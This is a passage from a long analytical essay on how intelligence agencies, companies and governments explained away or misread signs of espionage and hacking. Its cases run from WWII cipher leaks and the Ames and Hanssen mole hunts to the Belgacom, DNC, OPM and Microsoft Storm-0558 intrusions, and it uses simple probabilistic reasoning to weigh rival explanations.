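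A digest of the review, quoted by Joseph, claimed that small economies in cipher security "very nearly lost us the war". This is probably an overstatement, because OP-20-G judged that the Germans' intelligence on convoys was never better than in May 1943, when the U-boats were losing. On 24 May, German headquarters used a decrypted American message to send 16 U-boats against a convoy bound for Gibraltar. The Americans read that order, and an escort carrier group reached the patrol line before the convoy did.

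### Cairo and the Netherlands

Reading German messages helped the Allies find another leak. From the autumn of 1941, the US military attaché in Cairo, Colonel Bonner Fellers, sent Washington detailed reports on British forces and plans. Italian agents had copied his code at the American embassy in Rome, and the Germans could read it too, so General Rommel often received the reports soon after Washington did. British codebreakers saw from the German messages that the enemy had an excellent source in Cairo. The leak could have come from a mole at British headquarters, but the content of the messages pointed to Fellers's reports. The Americans gave him a new cipher at the end of June 1942.

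In both cases the Allies could compare what the enemy knew with what they themselves had sent. The German navy could not read the machine ciphers that carried much of the Allies' operational traffic, so it had to rely on a weaker test, using the Allied estimates of U-boat positions. The Atlantic Section also worked more methodically than the German inquiries. It kept a running list of suspicious cases, which eventually reached 39 for the first half of 1943, and returned to old cases when new files arrived. Someone who only suspected Cypher No. 3 in February could therefore build on that suspicion in March and May instead of starting again.

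The British did much worse in the Netherlands, where they ignored a warning that one of their radio operators had been captured. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents to organize sabotage in occupied Europe, gave its operators security checks, small deliberate errors that they were to leave out if they were captured. German counter-intelligence caught the operator Huub Lauwers in March 1942 and made him transmit to London. He left out his check, but SOE still arranged to send more agents, and the Germans met them as they landed. The Germans captured about fifty agents in all and killed most of them.

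SOE's Dutch section put the missing security checks down to carelessness or poor conditions, which was not absurd, since free operators sometimes forgot their checks too. But suppose, for illustration, that one free operator in five left out the check in a given message, and half of all captured ones did. A single omission would be 2.5 times as likely from a captured operator as from a free one, and omissions by four different operators would be about 39 times as likely if all four were captured as if all four were free. Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, later recalled as another warning sign that messages from the Netherlands had almost none of the coding mistakes that agents under pressure usually made. London learned the truth only after two captured agents escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland.

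## When is a traitor the right explanation?

When the CIA began losing its agents in the Soviet Union in 1985, it first suspected that the Soviets had got into its communications. A suspicion of that kind would have been correct for the German navy, but the CIA's agents were being betrayed by a mole, who kept spying until his arrest in 1994.

### Ames and the lost agents

Aldrich Ames ran the branch that checked the CIA's Soviet agents for signs of betrayal. On 13 June 1985 he handed a Soviet diplomat in Washington several pounds of documents that identified more than ten important sources. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the Soviets then arrested some agents, others went home on leave and never came back, and by the autumn of 1986 as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had collapsed or run into trouble. Ten agents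 were eventually executed.

Another traitor, Edward Lee Howard, made the losses harder to explain. The CIA had dismissed him in 1983, and he had apparently given details of several operations to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. He fled in September 1985 after a defector exposed him. When the CIA counted its losses in mid-1988, it found 16 compromised agents. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six, so there had to be a second cause. The division that ran Soviet operations had already realized this by the end of 1985.

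The CIA Inspector General's 1994 review of the case lists three candidates for that cause: careless work by the agents or their handlers, an intrusion into the Moscow station or the agency's communications, and a mole. The CIA tested its communications with probes in late 1985, and the KGB did not visibly react. This proved little, because the KGB could have intercepted the probes and chosen not to react, just as an enemy might stay away from a false U-boat meeting. The idea of a technical break came back in 1987, when a Marine guard said that a colleague, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The guard withdrew the story, but investigators spent months on it.

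A senior official reviewed the lost cases and found that problems within each one could explain its failure. Most secret operations probably contain some mistake, so the useful comparison was with agents who had made similar mistakes and survived. The CIA's task force never comprehensively studied the surviving cases.

The KGB endangered Ames by arresting so many agents at once. His handlers told him that they regretted the danger and that their political leaders had left them little choice. Some CIA officers also doubted that there was a mole because of these sudden arrests, since they reasonably expected a service with a source inside the CIA to protect him by moving slowly. The KGB then tried to protect Ames by supplying other explanations for the losses, much as the Allies had done with their reconnaissance aircraft. It spread word that Howard was to blame and made captured agents appear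 to be free. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the cases had failed through poor technique, and the CIA spent two years analysing his information.

One clue did point to a mole. In January 1986 the Soviet division sharply restricted access to its operations, and its new agents seemed to survive. Ames had left for language training the previous October and moved to Rome in July 1986. Some officers later concluded that the problem had gone away, but late in 1987 the CIA learned that the Soviets had arrested three more agents, all recruited before 1985. A mole who had lost access could betray only the agents he already knew about, whereas a continuing break into the CIA's communications would have endangered the new agents too. The clue was not conclusive, since the KGB might have spared the new agents to protect its source.

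The CIA did not systematically investigate the people with access to the lost cases until 1991. Its task force had four members, and the one security investigator assigned to the problem spent over a year checking 90 employees of an office that had no access to those cases. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living far beyond his means, and the investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage. The investigator had recently traced another officer's unexplained money to a spouse's inheritance. Ames told a similar story about his Colombian wife's family, which a hasty inquiry in Bogotá seemed to confirm. He also passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991.

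In the summer of 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had had access and picked 29 for closer attention, including Ames. The decisive evidence came in August 1992, when the team matched deposits in his bank accounts with his meetings with the Soviet diplomat. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that this information had been available since 1986. It recommended that the CIA start checking everyone with access as soon as it learns of a compromise, without first ruling out a technical break.

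### Hanssen and the wrong agency

Late in 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had also arrested its two best sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had betrayed them in June 1985, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialized in Soviet counterintelligence, betrayed them again that October.

A six-person task force tried to establish who in the FBI had known about the two men. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), it could not, because the FBI's control of documents was so poor. The task force therefore investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. That was true, but it was little reason to think there was no spy, because without a list of who had known, the task force would probably have found no evidence either way.

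After Ames's arrest, the FBI searched for another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging. It was right that one existed, but it assumed that he worked for the CIA and focused on one officer there. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General considers the first choice of suspect understandable. The FBI went wrong later, when the squad remained convinced of the officer's guilt even though a long investigation had produced no conclusive evidence. It sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that concealed the doubts of several senior managers. Throughout, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one of them.

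Hanssen found the investigation in the FBI's computer system in 1999 and learned the suspect's name within a day. He also searched the system repeatedly for his own name and address and for the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records. The FBI discovered its mistake in late 2000, when it obtained KGB material from a Russian source that included a tape of the mole's voice. Investigators who expected to hear the CIA officer recognized Hanssen instead. By then, the CIA officer had spent more than a year on leave under suspicion.

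The FBI found it easier to blame a mole at the CIA, just as the German navy had found it easier to blame a captured key sheet. Both organizations accepted that there was a compromise but preferred the explanation that required them to change the least.

### What separates a mole from a system break

A break in a communications system exposes what passes through it, while a mole can expose anything he or she can see, including secrets that were never transmitted. Investigators can use this difference to help tell the two apart if they know which secrets leaked, who had access to them and when each one was created.

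| | Single theft of keys | System break | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaks | Messages in the stolen keys | Anything sent through the flawed system | Anything the person can see, on any system |
| After a key change | Losses stop | Losses resume when the attacker catches up | Losses continue, unless the mole only had the old keys |
| After a suspect's transfer | No change | No change | New secrets are safe if the person can no longer see them |

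A loss that occurs after a suspect is transferred does not clear the suspect, because arrests can come long after the betrayal. The Soviets arrested some agents two years after Ames had named them. The relevant test is whether secrets created after the transfer also leak.

Access lists can mislead too, because an organization may have more than one leak. Anyone who looked for a single person with knowledge of every American loss in 1985 and 1986 might have ruled out Howard, Ames and Hanssen, although all three were guilty. It is better to set aside the losses that a known traitor can explain and then look for people with access to the rest, as the CIA did with Howard's list. The organization should still keep the explained losses on file, because two people can betray the same secret, as happened with Motorin and Martynov.

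### Websites in Iran and China

After 2010 the CIA again had to decide whether to blame a traitor or its communications system, and this time the system was at least partly to blame. Over two years the Chinese authorities dismantled the agency's network of agents in the country. Former officials told Foreign Policy that about 30 people died (*Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents*, 2018). A joint CIA and FBI task force considered a mole, sloppy work and a breach of the covert communications system as possible causes. The New York Times reported in 2017 that investigators had been bitterly divided over whether the cause was a mole or a technical breach.

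The suspected mole was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer who had worked in Beijing. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence secrets to China, but his plea did not establish how much of the damage he caused. The former officials doubted that he could have caused all of it, because compartmentation should have kept the agents' identities from him. They also noticed that the Chinese moved quickly and always seized the right people.

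The technical evidence was strong. The CIA gave new, untested sources a temporary internet system that was supposed to be separate from the main one, which trusted agents used. When the FBI and the National Security Agency tested the temporary system, they found that someone with access to it could get into the main one. A single double agent could therefore have exposed many others, but the tests did not establish that the Chinese got in this way. Some of the exposed agents had not been active users of the system, though the Chinese could have found them by following people they had already identified. The Chinese could also have learned about the system from Lee, so the two theories may describe parts of the same operation. The task force concluded that several causes had combined.

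The trouble had started earlier in Iran, where officials learned in 2009 that the United States had discovered secrets of their nuclear programme and began a mole hunt. They were right to look for people. Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018) reports that they found one website the CIA used for hidden messages, possibly through a double agent, and then found others with Google because the sites were too similar. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later did the same with public records. Schneier's *Security Vulnerabilities in Covert CIA Websites* quotes its finding that it could identify 885 sites starting from a single one.

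John Reidy, a contractor, warned the CIA about the weakness years before the losses, according to the National Security Archive (2018), but the agency did not act. He lost his job in 2011 after arranging to testify to a congressional committee. Dorfman and McLaughlin (2018), in *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran*, report that the system stayed unrepaired until more than two dozen sources had died in China. In 2013, hundreds of CIA officers worked to take down and rebuild the websites and to move agents to safety. Most of this account rests on anonymous former officials, but Citizen Lab's work confirms that the sites had a serious flaw.

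Hosseini, an Iranian agent for the CIA, wondered whether the agency had sold him out, because his interrogators knew things he had never told anyone. Schectman and Sharafedin, who investigated his case for Reuters, blame the CIA's communications system instead. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* says only that Iran's discovery of the network may have led to his capture.

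### Walker's keys

Sometimes an insider makes a sound cipher look broken. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and sold a key list for a cipher machine. He kept selling keys for years. Before he retired from the navy in 1976, he recruited a friend with similar access, Jerry Whitworth, and he later recruited his brother and his son.

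The Soviets also needed the machines, or enough knowledge to copy them. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* with cipher equipment aboard, and probably shared the equipment with the Soviets. The Americans had designed their machines to remain secure after a capture, as long as the keys changed. The German navy had reasoned the same way about U-110, and for a well-designed machine the reasoning was sound. It failed here because Walker kept delivering the new keys. The KGB also gave him a small device for tracing the wiring of a machine's rotors.

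American officers later recalled that the crews of Soviet ships seemed to know the plans for naval exercises. A leak that continued through every key change might have looked like a break in the cipher machine itself, but replacing the machine would not have ended it, since Walker could have sold the new keys as well. The best clue would have been that he sold keys for several different machines. A flaw in one design exposes only the messages sent on machines of that design, so when messages from unrelated machines leak, investigators should look at the people who handle the keys for all of them.

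The evidence finally came from Walker's former wife, Barbara, who told the FBI about him in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her thought she had been drinking and recommended no action. Another official reviewed the report months later, and the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985.

### A seller's assurance

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold many governments cipher machines with a deliberate flaw. The CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell these machines so that they could read the customers' messages. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters exposed the arrangement in 2020, relying largely on an internal CIA history.

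During the Falklands crisis in 1982, a British member of parliament, Ted Rowlands, said publicly that Britain had been reading Argentine diplomatic messages for years, which gave Argentina good reason to suspect its cipher machines. Crypto AG, the company that supplied them, sent its mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to Buenos Aires. He suggested that the Americans had probably broken an old speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable. They kept buying from the company. His explanation was plausible, but Argentina had asked the one party certain to defend the product. An independent examination of the machine, or a false message sent only through it, would have been a better test.

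Iran suspected the right company but looked for a human culprit. In March 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and questioned him for nine months. He did not know that the machines were rigged, so he could not confess, and Iran learned nothing about them. The company paid about $1 million for his release, and his public complaints afterwards led several governments to cancel or suspend their contracts. According to the CIA history, Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

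The company's own engineers saw better evidence. In the 1970s one of them, Peter Frutiger, fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, and American codebreakers could no longer read the messages. The company dismissed him. Syria could not have seen that the codebreakers had lost access, but their loss shows what a successful repair looks like to an attacker.

### Angleton and the wrongly accused

James Angleton headed the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974 and became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the agency. The Senate Intelligence Committee says he suspected virtually every Soviet agent the CIA recruited and every officer who recruited them. Some officers lost their jobs without adequate grounds. One, Peter Karlow, had to leave in 1963, partly because his family's original name began with K, which matched a defector's hint about the mole. He waited more than twenty years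 for compensation. Amid the same suspicion, the CIA locked up Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years before accepting him as genuine.

Angleton's theory was hard to disprove. If a Soviet source supplied poor information, the KGB might be controlling him, and if he supplied good information, it might be bait. Evidence that fits a theory whichever way it turns out has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence in the theory.

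Suspicion based on character is only slightly better. Suppose that exactly one of the 198 people on the joint team's list was a spy, and that half of all spies and a tenth of innocent employees have some trait, such as heavy drinking or careless spending. About 20 innocent people on the list would have the trait, and someone who had it would still have only a 2.5 per cent chance of being the spy. The investigator who checked the 90 employees in the late 1980s had this problem. He found ten suspects and reported that there were so many "problem personalities" that no one stood out.

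If deposits that follow secret meetings were a thousand times as likely from a spy as from an innocent officer, they would raise the probability that an officer is a spy from 2.5 per cent to about 96 per cent.

Angleton's methods also made it harder to catch Ames. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the reaction against him had weakened counterintelligence, especially in the Soviet division, and that officers there too readily dismissed the possibility of a spy among them. The CIA Inspector General agreed that counterintelligence had never recovered its legitimacy, but thought people also used the "Angleton Syndrome" as an excuse to downplay it.

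An organization can limit what a suspect sees without accusing anyone. In 1988 the CIA kept an officer away from sensitive operations even though he could account for his money, which he had inherited. Two years later it put Ames, who was already under suspicion, in its Counterintelligence Center, where he could see files on nearly every double agent the United States controlled.

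## How have companies and governments dismissed signs of state hacking?

A hacker who copies files leaves the originals in place, so the owner of a network seldom sees evidence as obvious as an arrested agent or a lost tanker. The first sign is more often a malfunctioning program or a call from someone who has noticed odd traffic. Some organizations never examined such signs, while others judged them harmless or accepted that a hacker had got in but underestimated how far the intrusion went.

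### A fault in the mail system

In the summer of 2012, employees of Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, stopped receiving some of their email. The company attributed the brief problem to a technical fault, according to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking. In June 2013 the problem returned, worse than before, after a Windows update to the mail server. The Intercept's *Operation Socialist* (2014) reports that the administrators asked Microsoft whether the update could be the cause, but Microsoft could not work out what was wrong either.

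When Belgacom's security experts looked more closely, they found spying software disguised as Microsoft software. It had infected more than 120 computer systems, including up to 70 personal computers. The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had put it there to reach the links between Belgacom and its foreign partners, which carried communications between Europe and the rest of the world.

The administrators' first guess was reasonable. Mail servers often fail for ordinary reasons, and GCHQ had no motive to disrupt the mail, so its software probably caused the messages to go missing by accident. But the 2013 update could not explain why the same thing had happened a year earlier. A fault that returns, and that even the manufacturer cannot diagnose, is better evidence of tampering than one with a known cause. The administrators could have checked for tampering fairly easily by comparing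 the programs on the server with clean copies from Microsoft.

In September 2013, Belgacom said it had seen no indication of any effect on customers or their data. The Intercept (2018) reports that GCHQ had planted bugs in the most sensitive parts of the network and tapped communications the company processed. Both statements could be accurate, since a company that had missed the bugs for a year might also have been unable to tell what they had copied.

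Experts can also examine such a sign and fail to find the cause. In 2020 the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running SolarWinds network software, but nobody found the Russian code hidden in that software until December, about six months later.

### Sabotage disguised as breakage

The attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was designed to look like an ordinary malfunction. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the industrial controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning very fast. At long intervals it pushed them above their safe speed or slowed them almost to a stop, then returned them to normal. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analysed the code, found that it also recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the operators during an attack, so they saw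 nothing wrong until they later found broken machines.

Iran's centrifuges were an old design that broke often, so a moderate number of extra failures did not look strange. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the people behind the Stuxnet cyberattack wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and that Iran fired some staff.

By Sanger's account, though, the Iranians would shut down a whole group of 164 centrifuges to look for sabotage when a few failed. They came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. This was a good test because a person standing next to a centrifuge could hear it change speed. Checking the control-room displays again could not have revealed the attack, since the sabotaged controllers supplied the readings.

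In June 2010, a small security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet on an Iranian customer's computers, which kept restarting. Outside analysts estimated that it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. That November, President Ahmadinejad acknowledged that enemies had used software to cause problems, but only in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

### Seven months of phone calls

In September 2015, FBI agent Adrian Hawkins called the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, to report that hackers linked to the Russian government had compromised at least one DNC computer. The switchboard sent him to the help desk, which passed him to Yared Tamene, a contractor working as the committee's IT director. *The Perfect Weapon* (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016) quotes an internal memo in which Tamene wrote that he could not tell whether the call was a prank.

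Tamene looked up the hackers' name, "the Dukes", and briefly searched the computer logs but found nothing. In October he didn't return several voicemails from the agent, Hawkins, because, according to the memo, he had nothing to report. In November Hawkins told him that a DNC computer was sending information to Russia. The committee's chairwoman and chief executive later said that nobody had told them about these early warnings.

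Under oath, Tamene described a more serious effort. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017), he told his supervisor about every conversation, and his team searched again after each one. He never called Hawkins, but he took the agent's calls when they reached him. At first the FBI gave him only the last part of a web address, without a date, a time or the number of the computer involved. In February 2016 Hawkins met him in person and gave him a few strips of paper with the times of some suspicious traffic in December. The other details were blacked out, and the team still found nothing.

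Tamene testified that his concern was four or five out of ten and that finding nothing in his searches did not reduce it, because it is hard to prove a negative. A rough calculation shows that his reasoning was sound. Suppose he thought there was an even chance that Hawkins, the caller, was a real FBI agent, and assumed that real FBI warnings are right nine times in ten. He would then have put the probability of an intrusion at 45 per cent. If his logs had a one in five chance of showing such an intruder, finding nothing would have lowered the probability to 40 per cent. Once he knew that Hawkins was a real agent, the same empty search would have left the probability at 88 per cent.

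Tamene's mistake was to keep repeating a weak test. He could have confirmed the caller's identity on the first day by calling the FBI's switchboard, and the committee could then have hired specialists with better tools. He did suspect that the old firewall was not recording the right traffic, and he got approval in December to buy a new one. Budgeting, delivery and installation took most of the winter, and the new firewall was running in March.

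On 28 April 2016 his team noticed someone opening the password stores of several users on a Windows server. He recalled that even this could have been a badly written program, but the team worked through the night to find out. The intruder belonged to a second Russian group, separate from the one the FBI had warned about. The committee then hired CrowdStrike, a security company, which brought in its own tools and found the first group as well within days.

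The delay had serious consequences. The second group belonged to Russian military intelligence. During the presidential campaign, it published the committee's documents and emails through invented personas and WikiLeaks. The committee's chairwoman and most of her top aides resigned. Specialists hired in the autumn of 2015 would have had a good chance of catching the second group when it broke in. They could not have protected the campaign chairman's private email account, which hackers broke into separately.

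The FBI shares the blame. Hawkins avoided emailing the DNC because the hackers might have read the message, but for months he did not visit its offices, which were half a mile from his own. According to CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies*, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that both sides communicated inadequately and that the FBI should have taken its warnings to more senior DNC officials much sooner. The DNC had been wary of the FBI, which was investigating Hillary Clinton's email server at the time.

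After the intrusion became public in June, White House officials accepted that Russia was responsible but mistook it for ordinary espionage of the kind earlier campaigns had suffered. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* records that hardly anyone in the administration had considered that Russia might publish what it stole. As late as mid-July, after the first documents had appeared, most officials did not think Russia was trying to influence the election.

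### Seven passwords at Nortel

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, knew about a break-in for years and treated it as a problem of stolen passwords. Hackers had been inside its network since about 2000, using seven passwords belonging to senior executives, including the chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that the company found out in 2004, when an employee asked an executive about documents he had apparently downloaded but knew nothing about. Nortel changed the seven passwords. Months later Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation, saw that computers on the network were still sending data to China.

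Like the German navy's new keys, the new passwords could not stop an intruder who had another way in, such as spying software on the computers where employees typed them. In 2009 Shields found such software on company laptops, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012). Rootkits, which are programs that conceal other programs, hid the software while it sent email and other sensitive information to servers near Beijing through an encrypted channel.

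Shields said that management ignored his recommendations for protecting the network. He sent his report to the chief executive, Mike Zafirovski, in 2009, the year Nortel filed for bankruptcy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clueless in Canada* (2012) also reports his claim that the company began selling its assets without first securing its networks or disclosing the hacking. Buyers may therefore have connected infected machines to their own networks.

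Zafirovski told the Journal that the people who had looked into the hacking did not believe it was a real issue. Most of the public record comes from Shields, who had an interest in being proved right, so it is hard to know how strong a case he presented at the time. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos warned against assuming the hackers were Chinese just because the data went to China. The hackers took research reports and business plans over about a decade, but nobody has shown that this caused the bankruptcy.

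### The second intruder

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the government's personnel files and, in 2014, also held the results of its background checks for security clearances. That March, the Department of Homeland Security told OPM that data was leaving its network between ten at night and ten in the morning. OPM took the warning seriously and, with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency, watched the hacker for two months to learn what he was after. When he came close to the background checks and began recording database administrators' keystrokes, OPM decided to expel him.

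The agency called the operation the "Big Bang". Over a long weekend at the end of May, it reset administrators' accounts, replaced those the hacker had used and took the affected computers offline. But on 7 May a second intruder had logged in with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background checks. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) follows what this intruder did next:

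- **July and August 2014:** copied the background checks
- **December 2014:** copied personnel records
- **March 2015:** copied fingerprints

In July 2014, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) responded to press reports about the first hacker by saying that no personal information had left its network. That may have been true of the first hacker, who had taken technical documents about the systems that held background checks. But those documents would have been useful to anyone planning to steal the checks themselves, so their theft was a reason to look for other intruders.

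When the first hacker's activity stopped, OPM took this as a sign that its network was clean, but that activity would have stopped whether or not anyone else was there. A better test would have been to search every computer for malicious software with tools that did not rely on knowing the first hacker's methods. When the agency eventually used such a tool, made by a company called Cylance, an engineer said it "lit up like a Christmas tree" with detections.

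An OPM contractor noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org in April 2015, eleven months after the second intruder had arrived. Someone had registered the address under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. A week later, the agency's chief information officer told Congress that OPM's antiquated technology might have helped protect it in the earlier breach, and the next day OPM decided it had a major incident.

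The thefts from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management affected more than 21.5 million people and included the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Krebs on Security (2016) recounts that the CIA withdrew officers from the U.S. embassy in Beijing. The CIA did its own background checks, so its officers could be missing from the stolen files. China could have compared the files with the embassy's staff and looked more closely at anyone who wasn't in them.

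The House committee's Republican majority called the breach preventable and accused OPM of misleading the public about the damage. Citing the intruders' similar targets, methods and timing, it also disputed OPM's position that the two breaches were unrelated. Beth Cobert, who took over the agency after its director resigned, disagreed with much of the report. CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack* quotes her as saying that the report "does not fully reflect where this agency stands today". The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, thought some of the criticism was unfair and wanted more attention to the contractors. Cylance's founder said the agency could have done better but had taken the matter very seriously once it was sure there was a breach.

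### An alert that worked and an explanation that did not

The State Department responded unusually well to an ambiguous alert during the 2023 theft of American officials' email. Its security staff had written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. The rule had produced false alarms before, and when it raised several alerts on 16 June, the activity could have been normal. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the staff rated the matter as moderate, investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day.

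Within three days they had confirmed an intrusion, partly because they noticed that the alerts concerned the mailboxes of people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. A spy was much more likely than a faulty program to affect those employees in particular.

Microsoft first assumed the usual explanation, that someone had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. On its early advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices, especially iPhones, and learned nothing from them. After ten days, Microsoft discovered that a Chinese group it calls Storm-0558 had one of the keys used to sign login tokens, so the group could create its own. A token is a piece of digitally signed data that Microsoft's identity system issues when a user logs in, and the mail service accepts it as proof of identity.

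Two failures made the stolen key far more useful than it should have been. It dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the procedure contributed to a major outage. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens meant it also gave access to company and government mailboxes. Routinely replacing the key would have ended the physical compromise caused by the theft, but Microsoft had to correct its software to fix the token-checking flaw, which was a system break.

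Microsoft cancelled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the group trying to trick the same victims into giving up their passwords. This was strong evidence that the repair had worked, because hackers who could still open the mailboxes would have had little reason to ask for passwords. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so any token signed with it had to come from the intruders. The company searched its logs for such tokens to identify the victims, who included 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts. The group had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

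Microsoft had more trouble finding out how the group had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a disloyal employee to a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and assigned teams to test them. On 6 September it announced that the investigation was over. It said that a computer had probably saved a copy of its memory, including the key, when it crashed in April 2021, and that the group had probably reached the copy through an engineer's hacked account.

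Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that it had never found a copy of memory containing the key. The company had realized soon after publishing its statement that it was wrong, but corrected it only on 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material", and its correction still named operational mistakes and the engineer's account as the leading hypothesis.

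The board disagreed, with good reason. If customers know how a thief got in, they can judge whether that route is now closed. The September statement let customers believe the route was known when it wasn't, which meant the thief might have other keys or be able to steal the next one.

### Warnings that look like attacks

Tamene had some reason to doubt that he was talking to the FBI, because hackers often pose as the people who protect against them. In March 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received an email, apparently from Google, warning him that someone had his password and telling him to change it. An aide asked a technician whether it was genuine, and the technician replied that it was "a legitimate email", although he later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". Someone clicked on the link in the email, and Russian hackers obtained about 60,000 of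 Podesta's messages.

In 2023, Microsoft warned people by text message, email and in-app notices that the hacking group Storm-0558 had read their email, but some of them mistook the warnings for spam. The FBI then changed its plans and arranged to contact every account owner it could identify.

Congressman Don Bacon also thought Microsoft's email looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and went directly to his account to change his password. A new password could not have stopped hackers with a forged token, but his response was safe whether or not the email was real. The same approach would have worked for Podesta, and the DNC could have applied it by calling the FBI back on a published number.

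### Evidence that nobody read

The State Department's rule relied on a log that recorded every time a program opened a message. Microsoft sold that log only with its premium licences, and the board heard that few customers who had it analysed it in detail. American government investigators imitated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in it. Other customers with the log could therefore have written a similar rule, though smaller organizations would have struggled. Most victims, including the Commerce Department, did not have the log, and Microsoft could not supply one afterwards because it had never collected the data.

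Organizations also delete old logs after a set period. In September 2025, Google's investigators described Chinese intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM and stayed in networks for 393 days on average. By then, many victims had deleted the logs that would have shown how the intruders entered. In many cases, nobody will be able to tell whether these organizations missed an early sign or never had one.

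It is also unclear whether anyone explained away a warning at F5, an American company whose equipment directs traffic to websites. In October 2025, F5 disclosed that hackers working for a state had kept long-term access to its systems and copied some of its source code. F5 had learned of this in August but did not say in its announcement whether anyone had noticed something odd before then, and long access alone does not show that anyone dismissed a warning.

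Outsiders usually learn how an organization explained away signs of hacking only from an official inquiry. In January 2025, the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies.

### Which cases fit the definition?

| Case | First known sign | What the organization concluded | Time until it knew better | Kind of error |
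|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgacom | Missing email, 2012 | Technical fault | About a year | Judged benign |
| Natanz | Unusual centrifuge failures | Bad parts or staff, with some suspicion of sabotage | Unclear; discovery in June 2010 | Judged benign, as the attacker intended |
| DNC | FBI call, September 2015 | Unconfirmed warning | Seven months | Neither confirmed nor dismissed |
| Nortel | Strange downloads, 2004 | Stolen passwords | Five years | Extent underestimated |
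| OPM | Official warning, March 2014 | One intruder, now expelled | Nearly 11 months after the expulsion | Extent underestimated |
| Microsoft | State Department's call, June 2023 | Stolen passwords or devices; later, a crashed computer | Ten days; then six months to correct the public account | Cause misstated |

Belgacom fits the definition of explaining away most closely, because its staff blamed a technical fault without running a test that could have ruled out an intruder. Nortel also fits if Shields's account is right, because the company assumed new passwords were enough and left the network unchanged, even after he had seen signs that they weren't.

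The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is only a partial example of this kind of dismissal. It acted on the first warning and replaced what it thought was compromised, but then accepted that the network was clean based on evidence that could not have revealed a remaining breach. Iran's Natanz enrichment plant is an example only for the period when its engineers trusted their instruments, and they seem to have stopped trusting them before they knew about Stuxnet.

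Tamene never concluded that the DNC's network was safe, so the case is a less clear example of denial than it looks. He could not confirm the FBI's warning, and he did not get it to anyone with the authority to spend money on it until April. A rule that every FBI warning goes to the chief executive the same day would have helped him more than better reasoning about rival explanations.

Microsoft's engineers dropped their first explanation within ten days, so the early investigation is not an example of explaining away evidence. The September statement, which Microsoft left uncorrected, is not an example either, because the company knew by November at the latest that its account was wrong.

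## How common is the error, and what do experiments say causes it?

Nobody knows how often organizations explain away evidence of espionage. To measure it, researchers would need a sample of warnings, including dismissed ones, and a way to learn later which were right. The published statistics cover narrower topics, such as how long intruders stayed in a network and who noticed them first.

### Intrusions that somebody found

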